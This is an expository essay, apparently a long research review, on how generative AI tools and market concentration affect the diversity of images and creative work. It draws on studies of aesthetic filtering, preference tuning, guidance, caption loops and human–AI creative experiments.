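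Diversity can rise when a few people adopt a tool, then fall below its original level once most people use it. Suppose two unaided works differ by D_H = 0.5, two works made with the tool differ by D_A = 0.3, and a work made with the tool differs from an unaided one by D_HA = 0.6. Diversity is 0.5 with no users, rises to 0.525 when a quarter of people use the tool, returns to 0.5 at one half, and drops to 0.3 when everyone uses it. The first users raise diversity whenever D_HA is larger than D_H. Nguyen and colleagues found that several of their measured curves peaked at partial adoption.

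The formula assumes that people who use AI are otherwise similar to those who don't, which may not be true when people choose for themselves. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by letting some participants choose whether to use it. The diversity they observed was within 0.03 of the predicted value in all three settings, on a scale where unaided work scores 1.

Nguyen and colleagues also allow for users who take only part of what the tool offers. In the simplest version of their model, each work made with the tool resembles the tool's own output with probability λ and unaided work otherwise. The formula then applies with λx in place of x, and D_A and D_HA describe the tool's unedited output. If 80 per cent of people use the tool and λ is a quarter, the effect on diversity is the same as if 20 per cent copied its output unchanged. Whether users accept the defaults therefore matters a great deal.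 The simple version leaves out works that neither the person nor the tool would have made alone, but a longer version includes a term for them.

### Many sources

The same reasoning extends from one tool to any number of sources. The formula that follows is a derivation made here, and not a published result. Let source i supply a share sᵢ of all images. Let wᵢ be its within-source diversity, the average difference between two of its images, and let bᵢⱼ be the between-source difference, the average difference between an image from source i and one from source j. Then

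D = Σ sᵢ² wᵢ + Σ sᵢsⱼ bᵢⱼ (for i ≠ j).

Now assume that every source has the same within-source diversity w and that every pair of sources has the same between-source difference b. The squared shares add up to the Herfindahl index H, which is the chance that two random images come from the same source, so

D = H·w + (1 − H)·b.

Take w = 0.2 and b = 0.4, which are illustrative numbers and not measurements. Three equal sources have H = 1/3, and diversity is 0.333. If the shares are 80, 10 and 10 per cent instead, then H = 0.66 and diversity is

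0.66 × 0.2 + 0.34 × 0.4 = 0.268.

A single source gives 0.2, and very many small sources give nearly 0.4. If b equals w, the result is 0.2 regardless of concentration.

| Sources | H | w | b | Collective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal sources | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.398 |
| Three equal sources | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.333 |
| Shares of 80, 10 and 10 per cent | 0.66 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.268 |
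| One source | 1 | 0.2 | none | 0.200 |
| Ten equal sources with shared components | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.245 |
| One source with a wider range | 1 | 0.35 | none | 0.350 |

With the same w and b, diversity would fall from 0.36 to 0.28 as the public's Herfindahl index rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the ends of its rough range. The difference is noticeable, but it depends on invented values of w and b.

Real sources are unlikely to all have the same w and b, and when they differ, concentration can increase diversity. Suppose one source has a within-source diversity of 0.35, two others have 0.1, and every pair of sources differs by 0.3. With equal shares, collective diversity is 0.261. If the first source takes 80 per cent of the market and the others split the rest equally, collective diversity rises to 0.328, because users have moved from two narrow models to a broad one.

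### When concentration matters

Under the equal-source formula, concentration lowers variety only if images from different sources differ more than images from the same source. The formula can also be written as D = b − H(b − w), so concentration can reduce variety by at most the gap b − w. If one measures difference as squared distance between embeddings, this gap is the squared distance between the average embeddings of two sources, so it can be zero but never negative. The gap seems to be large for a fixed prompt, since Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* that images from different models usually differ more than images from the same model.

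Shared components can make b small even when there are many suppliers. In the table, ten equal sources with b = 0.25 produce less variety than a market where one independent source has an 80 per cent share. *CSF* (2026) notes that Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, from different companies, use the same two text encoders, the components that turn a prompt into numbers. Many other models are adapted versions or blends of a few base models.

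*InstantFusion* (2026) gives a more direct sign of common structure. It stopped Stable Diffusion 3 partway through making a picture of a cup and passed the half-made image to FLUX.1 to finish. The finished picture had local flaws but kept the cup and its rough layout. A handover to Stable Diffusion 3.5, from the same family, was seamless. These results don't show how much sharing lowers b. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found that software can distinguish the pictures of four open models, but could not trace the differences to a particular component such as the training data or the decoder.

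A single supplier can also raise w. *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* (2025), for example, proposes a sampling method for existing models that aims to produce more varied pictures for the same prompt. A company could build a similar method into its app for all users at once. In the table, one source with w = 0.35 produces more variety than three independent sources with w = 0.2. Nguyen and colleagues also found that instructing a single language model to answer as different people made its unedited texts more diverse. A dominant company could therefore make its output more varied, but it may not have a reason to.

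Varied prompts raise w too, and a test with one fixed prompt cannot register this. The arithmetic is the same as before, with prompts in the place of companies. Let P be the chance that two users of a model have made the same request. Suppose two images differ by 0.1 on average if the prompt is the same and by 0.5 if it is not. A test with one prompt sets P to 1 and finds w = 0.1. If two users share a request one time in a hundred, then

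w = 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.496.

Varied prompts also raise b, because a picture of a lake from one company's generator and a wiring diagram from another's differ mainly in what the users asked for. The gap b − w may therefore be a small part of the total variety, even if it looks large in a test with one prompt.

Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, offer a way to separate the variety that comes from prompts from the variety that comes from the model. They compared two sets of pictures of a dog and a bird, all made with OpenAI's DALL·E 3. In one set, similar prompts produced many breeds. In the other, varied prompts put the same dog and bird into many scenes. The ordinary Vendi Score was higher for the varied scenes, and the conditional score, which takes account of prompts, was higher for the varied breeds. The conditional score is the better guide to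 what a model contributes. The ordinary score is more relevant to the variety people see, since viewers rarely know the prompt.

Fashion can undo the effect of varied prompts, since a craze like the Ghibli trend raises P and so lowers w.

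## Why one model's images resemble each other

Under the diversity formula, concentration reduces variety more when each generator's own output is narrower. Several steps in building and running a generator narrow its output. Developers train on pictures in which some subjects and looks are far more common than others. They discard pictures that a program scores as unattractive, tune the model towards what people prefer on average, and run it with a setting that makes images follow the prompt more closely but vary less.

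### What is common in the training pictures

A generator that had learned its training data perfectly would reproduce the proportions in that data. Suppose 60 per cent of the lake pictures show a sunset, 30 per cent show midday light and 10 per cent show fog. Two lakes from a perfect model would then differ in their light with a probability of

1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54.

Such a model would be exactly as varied as its data. A million people who typed "a lake" would still get about 600,000 sunsets.

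Generated pictures vary less than real ones. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compared real and generated pictures that had the same labels or captions, so different requests cannot explain the gap. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 20,000 real pictures scored 54.15 on a measure of variety that takes the labels into account. The best of four generators scored 49.95 and the worst 17.04. On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions, real photographs again varied more than the output of every generator. Stable Diffusion XL came closest and PixArt-Σ was furthest away. The gap grew with the number of pictures compared. None of these is a generator that most people use today, so the size of the gap in current products is unknown.

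### Filtering by a beauty score

The best-studied filter is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a program from the non-profit LAION that selects pictures for beauty. LAION published links to 5.86 billion captioned pictures from the web, and Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on a part that the program had selected. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audits the program.

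The predictor uses CLIP to turn a picture into an embedding, and a small network then turns the embedding into a score from 1 to 10 that estimates how much people would like the picture. LAION kept the pictures with English captions that scored at least 4.5, about 1.2 billion in total. It also released stricter selections, including one of about 625,000 pictures that scored 6.5 or more, which researchers often use to fine-tune generators.

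The 25 most common websites supply about 36 per cent of the 1.2 billion pictures and about 52 per cent of the 625,000 that pass the stricter cut. Shops and stock-photo agencies supply a smaller share of the top set, while sites where independent artists and photographers show their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px, supply a larger one. The top set also includes more pictures whose captions mention women than chance would predict, and fewer whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people.

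To see which art the predictor favours, Taylor and colleagues also ran it on 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western painting.

| WikiArt group | Works | Scored 6.5 or more | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 539 | 11.7% |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 693 | 4.9% |
| Landscapes | 13,358 | 505 | 3.8% |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 0 | 0% |
| Edouard Cortès | 214 | 208 | 97.2% |
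| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 0 | 0% |

Cortès painted Paris streets. On this scale nearly everything he made is better than almost everything by Picasso.

The ratings behind the scores came from a small and unusual group of people. About 60 per cent of the 428,632 pictures used to train the predictor are photographs from DPChallenge, the hobbyists' site. Another 34 per cent are early AI images that 294 enthusiasts rated on the chat service Discord, where the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4 per cent of the ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the rest, which were collected to help the predictor judge images containing text. Schuhmann has said that he decided how to combine the three sets by his own taste.

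Averaging the ratings narrows the selection further. The researchers who collected the DPChallenge photographs noticed that unconventional pictures tended to divide voters. A photograph that gets five 10s and five 1s averages 5.5, the same as one that everybody finds passable. A cutoff of 6.5 removes both but keeps a sunset that everyone rates 7.

How much variety a filter removes depends heavily on where the developer sets the cut. Of 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, only 177 scored 6.5 or more, and 132 of those were oil paintings or Japanese woodblock prints. A cut at 4.5 would remove much less, because the median score is above 4.5 in 17 of the museum's 19 departments. Some low scores may also have little to do with taste in art, since a catalogue photograph of a helmet, for example, is not meant to be attractive.

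A strict filter can make the lake pictures much less varied. Suppose it keeps 20 per cent of the sunsets, 5 per cent of the midday pictures and 2 per cent of the foggy ones. Sunsets then make up 88 per cent of the remaining pictures, and the chance that two pictures chosen at random differ in their light falls from 0.54 to 0.22.

Taylor and colleagues measured which pictures pass the filter but did not train a generator on them. Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, provide some indirect evidence that filtering carries over into the output. Their software gives two generators the same prompts, has another model list features that appear more in one set of pictures than the other, and then searches for the kinds of prompt that bring out each feature. When they compared four generators in pairs, PixArt and Playground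 2.5 often differed from the other two in similar ways. For instance, both tended to add flames when the prompt mentioned strong emotions.

Playground's images resemble PixArt's even though the two have different base models, and they differ from those of another generator that shares Playground's base, SDXL. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that the resemblance comes from the training pictures, because the developers of both PixArt and Playground selected highly aesthetic images. Four models are too few to confirm this, and the two teams may have made other choices in common. If they are right, companies that build their models separately can still end up with similar pictures because they filtered for the same kind of beauty.

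### Tuning to average preference

When developers tune a generator to human preferences, many use a preference model, a program that learns from people's choices between pictures to predict which one they would like better. The tuning then favours pictures that the preference model scores highly.

The score judges one picture at a time, so a generator earns nothing for making its second lake different from its first. If training aimed only at the highest average score, the best strategy would be to make the single highest-scoring lake every time. Developers can add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With the standard form of that penalty, the ideal result is

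new share of x ∝ old share of x · exp(score of x / λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If sunsets score higher than other lakes by an amount equal to λ, their share rises from 60 to 80 per cent. If the lead is 3λ, it rises to 97 per cent. A mild preference that most people share can therefore become a near-universal look when the penalty is weak.

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of preference tuning on FLUX.1, an open-weight generator. They wrote 3,200 prompts, each asking for a particular kind of face, artistic style, layout or photographic tone, and compared the model's images before and after tuning with several published methods. One method, Flow-GRPO, raised the preference score from 0.310 to 0.367 but cut the measure of how many styles the model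 covered from 0.179 to 0.044. Faces, layouts and tones also became less varied, and prompts for different people produced nearly identical faces. Because the prompts specified these features, the tuned model had lost some of its ability to vary on request, which is worse than defaulting to one look when a prompt leaves the choice open.

Other methods did better. When Flow-GRPO also rewarded closeness to the prompt, style coverage fell only to 0.133. SRPO raised it to 0.234, and the method proposed by Chen, Hu and colleagues raised it to 0.253. They designed both the test and the winning method, so there is some reason to doubt the size of their lead. But the SRPO result also supports the conclusion that, although preference tuning can narrow a generator a great deal, developers can avoid much of the damage.

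People's image preferences can also reflect qualities they don't think they are judging. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Among the real faces, people tended to give higher ranks to those they found more attractive, even when asked only about image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference. In a simulated leaderboard based on these rankings, attractive generated faces scored about 124 points higher than less attractive real ones on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess.

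Preference models also favour attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues varied 40 facial features one by one, and attractiveness had the strongest link with the score in four of the five models. Tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one of these models made its faces more attractive with each round of training, and also younger and more often female. In another test, the generator PixArt-α followed the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" until the researchers adjusted its starting noise to raise the preference score. The adjustment increased the faces' average attractiveness from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

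These are old generators, and companies may correct for such effects. A simple correction to the scores removed most of the link with attractiveness. The finding also extends beyond faces. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) found in *Position* that preference models give lower scores to deliberately ugly or abstract pictures, even when the pictures match the prompt perfectly.

*DIMCIM* (2025) separately measures whether an image generator varies its pictures without being asked and whether it can produce a specific variation when the prompt asks for it. The study found a trade-off between the two among leading models, so a model whose default images look alike may still serve a user who knows what to ask for.

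### Guidance

Most of the generators in these studies start from noise, and users or companies can run them with a setting called guidance. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook account, credits the usual version to Ho and Salimans, who introduced it at Google in 2022. During training, the developers hide the caption some of the time, so that the model learns to predict both with and without one. When the model makes a picture, it computes both predictions at each step and exaggerates the difference between them:

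prediction = without caption + w · (with caption − without caption).

At w = 1 the model follows its prediction for the caption. Higher values push the image further towards whatever distinguishes that caption from no caption.

*Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes the result as sampling, approximately, from a sharpened distribution. In the notation used here, the probability of a picture x for a prompt c becomes proportional to

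p(x) · p(c | x)ʷ,

where p(x) is how common the picture is overall and p(c | x) is how strongly it suggests the prompt.

Suppose a model can draw two kinds of picture for the prompt "a lake at dusk", a wide view with a low sun and a close-up of reeds in half-light. The two kinds are equally common overall, but a wide view is twice as likely to be captioned with those words. Without guidance, the model draws the wide view two times out of three, and two pictures differ in kind 44 per cent of the time. With guidance at w = 3, the odds of a wide view become 2³ to 1, or 8 to 1, and two pictures differ in kind only 20 per cent of the time. At w = 7 the odds are 128 to 1, and the close-up almost disappears, although it fits the prompt well, if less typically.

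Experimental results match the arithmetic. When *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) raised the guidance scale w from 3.5 to 7.5 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the Vendi Score fell, as did a measure of how much of the range of real pictures the model covers. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) argues that each further gain in closeness to the prompt reduces naturalness more than the one before, and that diversity falls too. Whoever runs the model chooses w, so the narrowing is partly a product decision. It is also partly reversible, because *Initialization is Half the Battle* raised variety at every level of guidance by choosing the starting noise more carefully.

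The evidence is stronger for guidance and preference tuning than for filtering, because researchers can change either one in a single model and compare the images. Testing a beauty filter the same way would require training a large generator twice. The MOSS-Image experiment with an extra filter came close to such a test, but it did not measure variety.

### How much one model's pictures vary

Naseh and colleagues set out to show that people could cheat on leaderboards by working out which model had made an anonymous picture. They took 280 prompts from a public leaderboard and had 22 models from eight companies make 30 pictures for each prompt. For every model and prompt, they averaged the embeddings of the 30 pictures into one point, and they assigned each anonymous picture to the model whose point was nearest.

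This simple method named the right model 91 per cent of the time. With only one reference picture per model, it was right about 62 per cent of the time, compared with less than 5 per cent by guessing. Such accuracy is possible only because one model's pictures for a prompt differ less from each other than from other models' pictures, but it doesn't show how large either difference is. Two models could be easy to tell apart and still produce pictures that look much the same to a casual viewer.

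The results also depended on the prompt. In a larger test with 11 models and more than two million pictures, the models were easy to tell apart on prompts such as "oil painting" and "anime portrait" but hard to tell apart on "city street", "landscape" and "logo". This could mean that each model varies more on plain requests, or that all of them produce similar streets and landscapes. In either case, spreading plain requests over several companies would add less variety than spreading requests for a distinctive style.

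Abstract words such as "loyalty" or "freedom" leave a generator far more choice than "a lake" does, since no single picture stands for them. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *ACVA-Bench*, gave six generators 150 abstract Chinese words with no hint about what to show, and collected three pictures per word from each. An AI judge scored how well each picture expressed its word, using questions that linguistics students had checked. The researchers then measured how much the three pictures differed in appearance and in the ideas behind them. They counted a set of three as low in variety if it fell below the median on both measures.

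| Generator | Pictures that expressed the word | Words with low variety, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 90.4% | 112 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 79.6% | 49 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 53.6% | 65 |
| GLM-Image | 48.7% | 19 |
| Qwen-Image | 12.7% | 26 |
| NextStep-1.1 | 10.2% | 37 |

OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 expressed the words best, but its images varied least. It repeatedly showed marriage as wedding rings and hearts, and freedom as a bird in flight. Some of the variety from models at the bottom of the table isn't useful, because a model can miss a word's meaning in many ways. Google's Gemini model is a more useful comparison because it expressed the words nearly as well as GPT-Image-2. It produced low-variety images for fewer than half as many words, so a model can be accurate without using a stock symbol every time.

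Pictures can also look different while repeating one idea. NextStep-1.1 changed the style and composition but kept the same metaphor in 31 per cent of its image sets. A measure that compares only appearance would count those sets as varied.

The study used only three pictures per word, its AI judge agreed only moderately with human raters, and it had no human baseline. Rings are the conventional symbol of marriage, so three illustrators given the same bare word might draw them too. But those illustrators would be one small group among many, while a single generator makes images for all its users. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may behave differently.

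### The loop of pictures and captions

The most widely reported evidence of sameness is an experiment by Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, published in *Patterns* in December 2025. Milton's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* and the publisher's press release describe the set-up. The team used a search algorithm to produce 100 varied prompts of at most 30 words, and SDXL made a picture from each. LLaVA, a model that describes images, then captioned the picture, and SDXL made a new picture from the caption. This cycle ran for 100 rounds.

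The runs kept drifting away from their prompts and ended in 12 recurring motifs. These included stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, urban night scenes, rustic buildings and sports imagery. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025) also lists ornate rooms and rainy European streets. In the run that began with the prime minister, the first picture showed a man in a suit against newsprint, and the 34th showed a classical library.

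The same pattern appeared when the team used longer prompts, made the models' choices more random, and tested four image generators and four captioning models. Most of the runs that continued for 1,000 rounds kept the motif they had reached by about the 100th, but a few suddenly switched to another several hundred rounds later.

Part of this result follows from the design. LLaVA received only the latest picture and SDXL only the latest caption, so a detail that one caption left out could return only by chance. Such a chain tends to lose its starting point whoever does the drawing and describing, so the prime minister's disappearance is unsurprising. The small number of endpoints is more informative, because a loop could lose its prompt and still move among thousands of subjects.

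People also lose details when they retell a story or redraw a picture from a description, and Elgammal concedes that this happens with humans and machines alike. A chain of people might end in stock scenes of its own, perhaps including lighthouses and cathedrals. Without a human chain for comparison, it is hard to say whether 12 motifs is a small number or how much of the convergence is peculiar to AI.

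SDXL and LLaVA also both date from 2023. Newer models follow prompts more closely and describe pictures in more detail, which could slow the drift. GPT-Image-2's results on abstract words give little reason to expect that it would end up with more varied images, but the only way to find out is to run the loop.

The experiment had no human user, so it is a poor guide to what a person receives after one or two attempts. Someone who asked for a prime minister and got a library would complain or start again. Conversations with Google's Nano Banana average about two and a half prompts, far fewer than the 34 rounds it took to reach the library, and the first picture in that run was reasonably faithful to the request. The experiment is a better guide to what automated systems might produce when they pass images and captions to each other unsupervised.

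Hintze thinks the motifs come largely from the training data, because people photograph the same sorts of things. That is plausible, but the experiment did not compare models trained on different pictures, and guidance, preference tuning or the captioning model's tendencies could produce the same effect. The team also says that keeping people involved may be essential if AI is to add to creative diversity. The experiment ran without people, so it does not show how much they would help.

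Elgammal concludes more broadly that images become more alike even before anyone trains new models on generated ones. The experiment supports this for closed loops, because no model was trained while it ran. Elgammal also holds that images are still pulled towards the average when people write the prompts and choose among the results. That may be true, but the studies of filtering, preference tuning and guidance are better evidence for it than the loop, in which no one wrote a second prompt or rejected a picture.

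## What happens to variety when people create with these tools

No one intervened in Hintze's loop of pictures and captions. People who use a generator write the prompts, judge the results and decide what to publish, and their choices can widen or narrow the range of images the model produces. To see which happens, researchers compare groups who create with AI to groups who create without it. The best-known result is about writing rather than images.

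### Stories that improve and converge

For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write short stories online and let some use story ideas from a language model. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the gains were largest for the less creative writers. But these stories also resembled one another more. Their similarity was 10.7 per cent higher when writers had access to one AI idea and 8.9 per cent higher with five, according to Wan and Kalman (2025) in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*.

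Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by accepting an AI's idea, but the group produces a narrower range of stories. Someone who reads one story benefits, and only someone who reads many will notice how similar they are.

The ideas all came from one prompt, which asked for a three-sentence summary of an adventure on another planet. Wan and Kalman ran it 30 times and got plots with an average similarity of 91, on a scale where 100 means identical. The writers in effect all got their ideas from the same source, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have converged if each had used a different one.

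How similar the results are also seems to depend on how much of the work the AI does. Wan and Kalman cite a study of advertising copy in which the texts became 60 per cent more similar when the AI wrote them and 32 per cent more similar when it only reviewed them.

### Sixty people sketch an avatar

Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, ran a similar test with pictures. In May 2023 they gave 60 people with some visual design experience 20 minutes to sketch as many ideas as they could for a chatbot's avatar, which had to seem kind, caring and intelligent. Twenty people had only pens, pencils and paper, 20 could also search Google Images, and 20 could also use Midjourney. Everyone first saw the same example, a cute robot with 14 distinctive features. Designers tend to copy an example they have just seen,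 which researchers call design fixation.

Two raters counted how many of the 14 features reappeared in each sketch and sorted all 277 sketches into 83 types. The table shows the estimates from the researchers' statistical models, converted into plain units.

| | No aid | Google Images | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features copied from the example, per sketch | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Types of avatar per person | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
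| Other participants who did not draw the same type | 86% | 85% | 83% |

People who used Midjourney copied the example most. Their ideas were also the least original, though the researchers call the difference negligible. Image search reduced the number of types per person slightly more than Midjourney did. People who searched drew fewer sketches, which accounts for their whole loss of variety. Midjourney users covered somewhat fewer types even for the same number of sketches, but the evidence for that is weak. With 20 people in each group, it is safer to conclude that both aids did worse than no aid, without ranking the two.

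The prompts help to explain the copying. Of the 117 prompts people typed into Midjourney, 44 per cent repeated at least one word from the written brief, and 57 per cent mentioned a robot or chatbot. Of the images Midjourney returned, 44 per cent showed humanoid robots much like the example. One person avoided robots by typing "goddess", but then drew three similar women's faces that closely followed Midjourney's pictures. Another started with "dragon", worked through eight sets of images and ended with an abstract design unlike anything in the brief.

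Looking at other people's pictures can therefore narrow a designer's ideas even without AI. But Google Images is also a single source, and it tends to show similar pictures to everyone who types the same words. The experiment tested the effect of having an outside source of pictures. It did not test what would happen if every designer had a different one.

### An art platform before and after

*Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024) examined months of artists' own work, rather than twenty minutes in a laboratory. It followed more than 53,000 artists on one of the largest art-sharing websites, about 5,800 of whom had taken up image generators, and compared changes in the adopters' work with changes in other artists' work over the same period.

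The adopters posted about seven extra works in the month they started and 15 in the next, then settled at a level still above their old one. The researchers estimated that output rose 25 per cent over the whole period. Viewers also liked the work more, with about 3 per cent of views leading to a favourite by the sixth month, up from 2 per cent before.

Zhou and Lee measured the novelty of a picture's subject separately from the novelty of its visual style. Among adopters, the average novelty of subjects fell, while the novelty of the most unusual subjects rose by a barely statistically significant amount. For visual style, both average and peak novelty fell. Adopters were therefore finding some new subjects but depicting them in increasingly familiar styles.

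The researchers suspect that formulaic prompts and shared add-ons are partly responsible, since people make and use many of these add-ons to get the same look every time. Because the artists chose whether to adopt the tools, a burst of enthusiasm could have led them both to adopt and to change their habits. Zhou and Lee checked for this in several ways, and their results held.

Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, studied the range of ideas in the work of 31,076 artists between August 2021 and December 2023. They described each work's subject in words, turned the words into embeddings and looked for the works at the outer edge. If each work were a pin on a board, a rubber band stretched around all the pins would touch the most extreme ideas and enclose the range of ideas the group had reached.

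After an open version of Stable Diffusion came out in October 2022, the band around the adopters' work grew faster than the one around the work of similar artists who used no AI. From the release of Midjourney onwards, the adopters also had about 2 per cent more works at the edge on average, but this was because they made more pictures. When the researchers adjusted for the difference in output, the adopters had about 2 per cent fewer.

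An image generator can increase the number of new subjects while lowering average novelty. Suppose a group of artists posts 100 pictures a month, and 10 have a subject that nobody has used before. With a generator, the group posts 200, of which 15 have a new subject. The platform gets five more new subjects a month, but the share of pictures with a new subject falls from 10 to 7.5 per cent.

The two studies are compatible, because pictures in the middle of the board don't affect the rubber band. Adding a thousand nearly identical portraits there would leave the band where it was but lower the average difference between two pictures. Zhou and colleagues also deliberately left out visual style, to study people's ideas rather than the model's rendering. Their result is good evidence against the claim that generators stop people from having new ideas, but it has little bearing on whether the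 pictures look alike.

Zhou and colleagues' most relevant finding for concentration is that new work became less concentrated among a few adopters. Before the generators arrived, a tenth of the future adopters made nearly 35 per cent of the works at the edge. Midjourney's release increased that share, but by the end of 2023 it had dropped to about 23 per cent, while in the other group it stayed above 30. Zhou and colleagues credit the drop to open models, which people can adapt to unusual subjects. The timing fits, but image tools of every kind were improving in those months, and artists were also learning to use them.

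### Seventy-three websites

The websites that Boussioux and colleagues studied in 2026 come closer to everyday use, because students built them for real businesses. The students did most of the work in Lovable, which turns a written description into a finished website. They were told they would get credit for original design that avoided "generic AI aesthetics".

In the grouping the researchers chose to present, six clusters held 64 of the 73 homepages, or 88 per cent. The largest had 21 sites, all with a broad banner above a grid of identical boxes, including those of two IT firms, a barber and an app for credit-card rewards. More than half of all the sites used one of two elegant serif typefaces for their headings. Knowing a business's sector removed only about a fifth of the uncertainty about which cluster its site fell into.

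The six clusters are less robust than the 88 per cent figure makes them seem, because their number depends heavily on the settings. The nine sites outside the clusters were also no more distinctive, on average, than the rest. Boussioux and colleagues compare their estimate of 12 effective designs with 21.6 effective kinds of business, but the apparent loss of almost half the variety means little. The business figure treats a bakery and a café as completely different, while the design figure takes partial resemblance into account.

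The study's main weakness is that it has no comparable websites made without AI. Seventy-three students with the same teacher, examples and assignment might have produced six familiar layouts with any tool, and some pasted the assignment text into their prompts. Boussioux and colleagues cite research that found websites becoming more alike after 2007, long before these tools existed, partly because designers shared software libraries and had to fit their pages to phones. Lovable was recommended but not required, so some sites may have been made with other tools. The researchers plan to compare the sites with older professional designs and with sites made from templates.

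Recordings of nine students working with AI provide some evidence on whether users accept the defaults. The students spoke 440 judgements of the AI's output aloud, and only 15 concerned originality. After about a quarter of their requests, they said nothing about the result. These counts are provisional because an AI model did the first round of coding and the researchers had not finished checking it.

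Students who felt more in charge of their site did not have a more distinctive one (the correlation was 0.06). In 48 of 78 written reflections, students discussed originality or the generic look of AI output, and several described deliberate efforts to avoid that look. But they could not see one another's sites as a set, so they had no way of knowing how common their own design was. In 65 feedback sessions, none of the businesses or customers who looked at the sites asked for one that looked less like others.

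### Phrases and pictures that people share

People also learn from one another how to use a generator. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied more than 6 million prompts from CivitAI, a website where people share pictures and adapted versions of Stable Diffusion. After removing exact repeats, they found that two thirds of the prompts in a sample of 2.5 million shared at least 16 of 20 words with another prompt. Typical phrases included "masterpiece", "best quality" and "8k". The effective number of words in use fell from about 3,500 in early 2024 to under 2,000 by April.

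The pictures became less varied at about the same time. Their Vendi Score mostly rose between October 2023 and February 2024, then dropped. Over the whole period, groups of prompts with more repeated phrases tended to produce less varied pictures (a correlation of −0.54).

One new model could explain both changes. Pony Diffusion XL, which came out in January 2024 and was trained mainly on anime, cartoon and similar images, responds to a fixed string of quality ratings at the start of a prompt. By February, 40 per cent of prompts contained such ratings. The pictures may have become more alike because people typed the same words or because many had moved to the same model, and the data cannot separate the two causes.

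Artbreeder holds daily "remix parties" that begin with one image. Participants use AI models to alter and combine it with images others have posted. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026) examined 130,882 images from 368 of these parties. Remixes differed less from their source images as a chain grew longer. The distance between them was 0.45 for the first remix and 0.30 after a dozen or more.

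Unusual images became more common in the first six to nine hours of a party and then less common. Over a party, the share of landscapes and architecture fell by about five percentage points, while the share of close-up portraits of women rose by about three. The Herfindahl index of the subject groups, a measure of concentration, rose by only 0.005. This is weak evidence that the range of subjects shrank, and the instructions encouraged some resemblance by asking people to keep part of the original.

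The drift towards portraits has two plausible causes, which Youngblood and colleagues say they cannot separate. The models may pull pictures towards whatever was most common in their training data, or the participants may simply like portraits. A comparison with people who remixed one another's pictures by hand would help distinguish the two. Participants gave slightly more likes to unusual images but preferred to build on simpler ones.

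Groups that include AI do not always converge on similar work. In a short-story experiment by Shiiku and colleagues, stories from mixed groups of people and AI agents grew more diverse over time (*The dynamics of collective creativity in human-AI hybrid societies*, 2025).

### Artists and laypeople with the same model

*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 professional artists, who had worked for 22 years on average, with 49 other people of similar education and language background. Everyone used the same fast version of Stable Diffusion XL with the same four random starting points, so identical prompts would have produced identical images, and any difference between the groups had to come from what they wrote.

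In one task, artists and laypeople saw a picture and had to make another that was as different from it as possible. The opening words of the prompt were fixed, so someone might have to start from "a photo of a gray classic Mini Cooper" and turn it into something else in 30 words or fewer. The artists' images were slightly further from the original than the laypeople's, and they also varied more as a group. On the similarity scale, the laypeople's images were 0.02 closer to their group's average than the artists' images were to theirs.

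Eisenmann and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-4o, which wrote prompts for the same image model. On average, its pictures were further from the originals than the artists' were, so a viewer who saw one of them might well have thought it more inventive than an artist's. But GPT-4o's pictures were also the most alike, 0.05 closer to their own average than the artists' were to theirs.

These differences are small, and the researchers measured them with CLIP, which is better at recognising subjects than styles. The artists came largely from one researcher's personal and professional network. They had also used AI more, although the analysis of how far images moved from the original accounted for that. Still, people with different skills got different amounts of variety from the same model. If amateurs make most of the images on a popular app, a test that uses professionals will probably overstate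 the variety that reaches the public.

### Using AI or using the same AI

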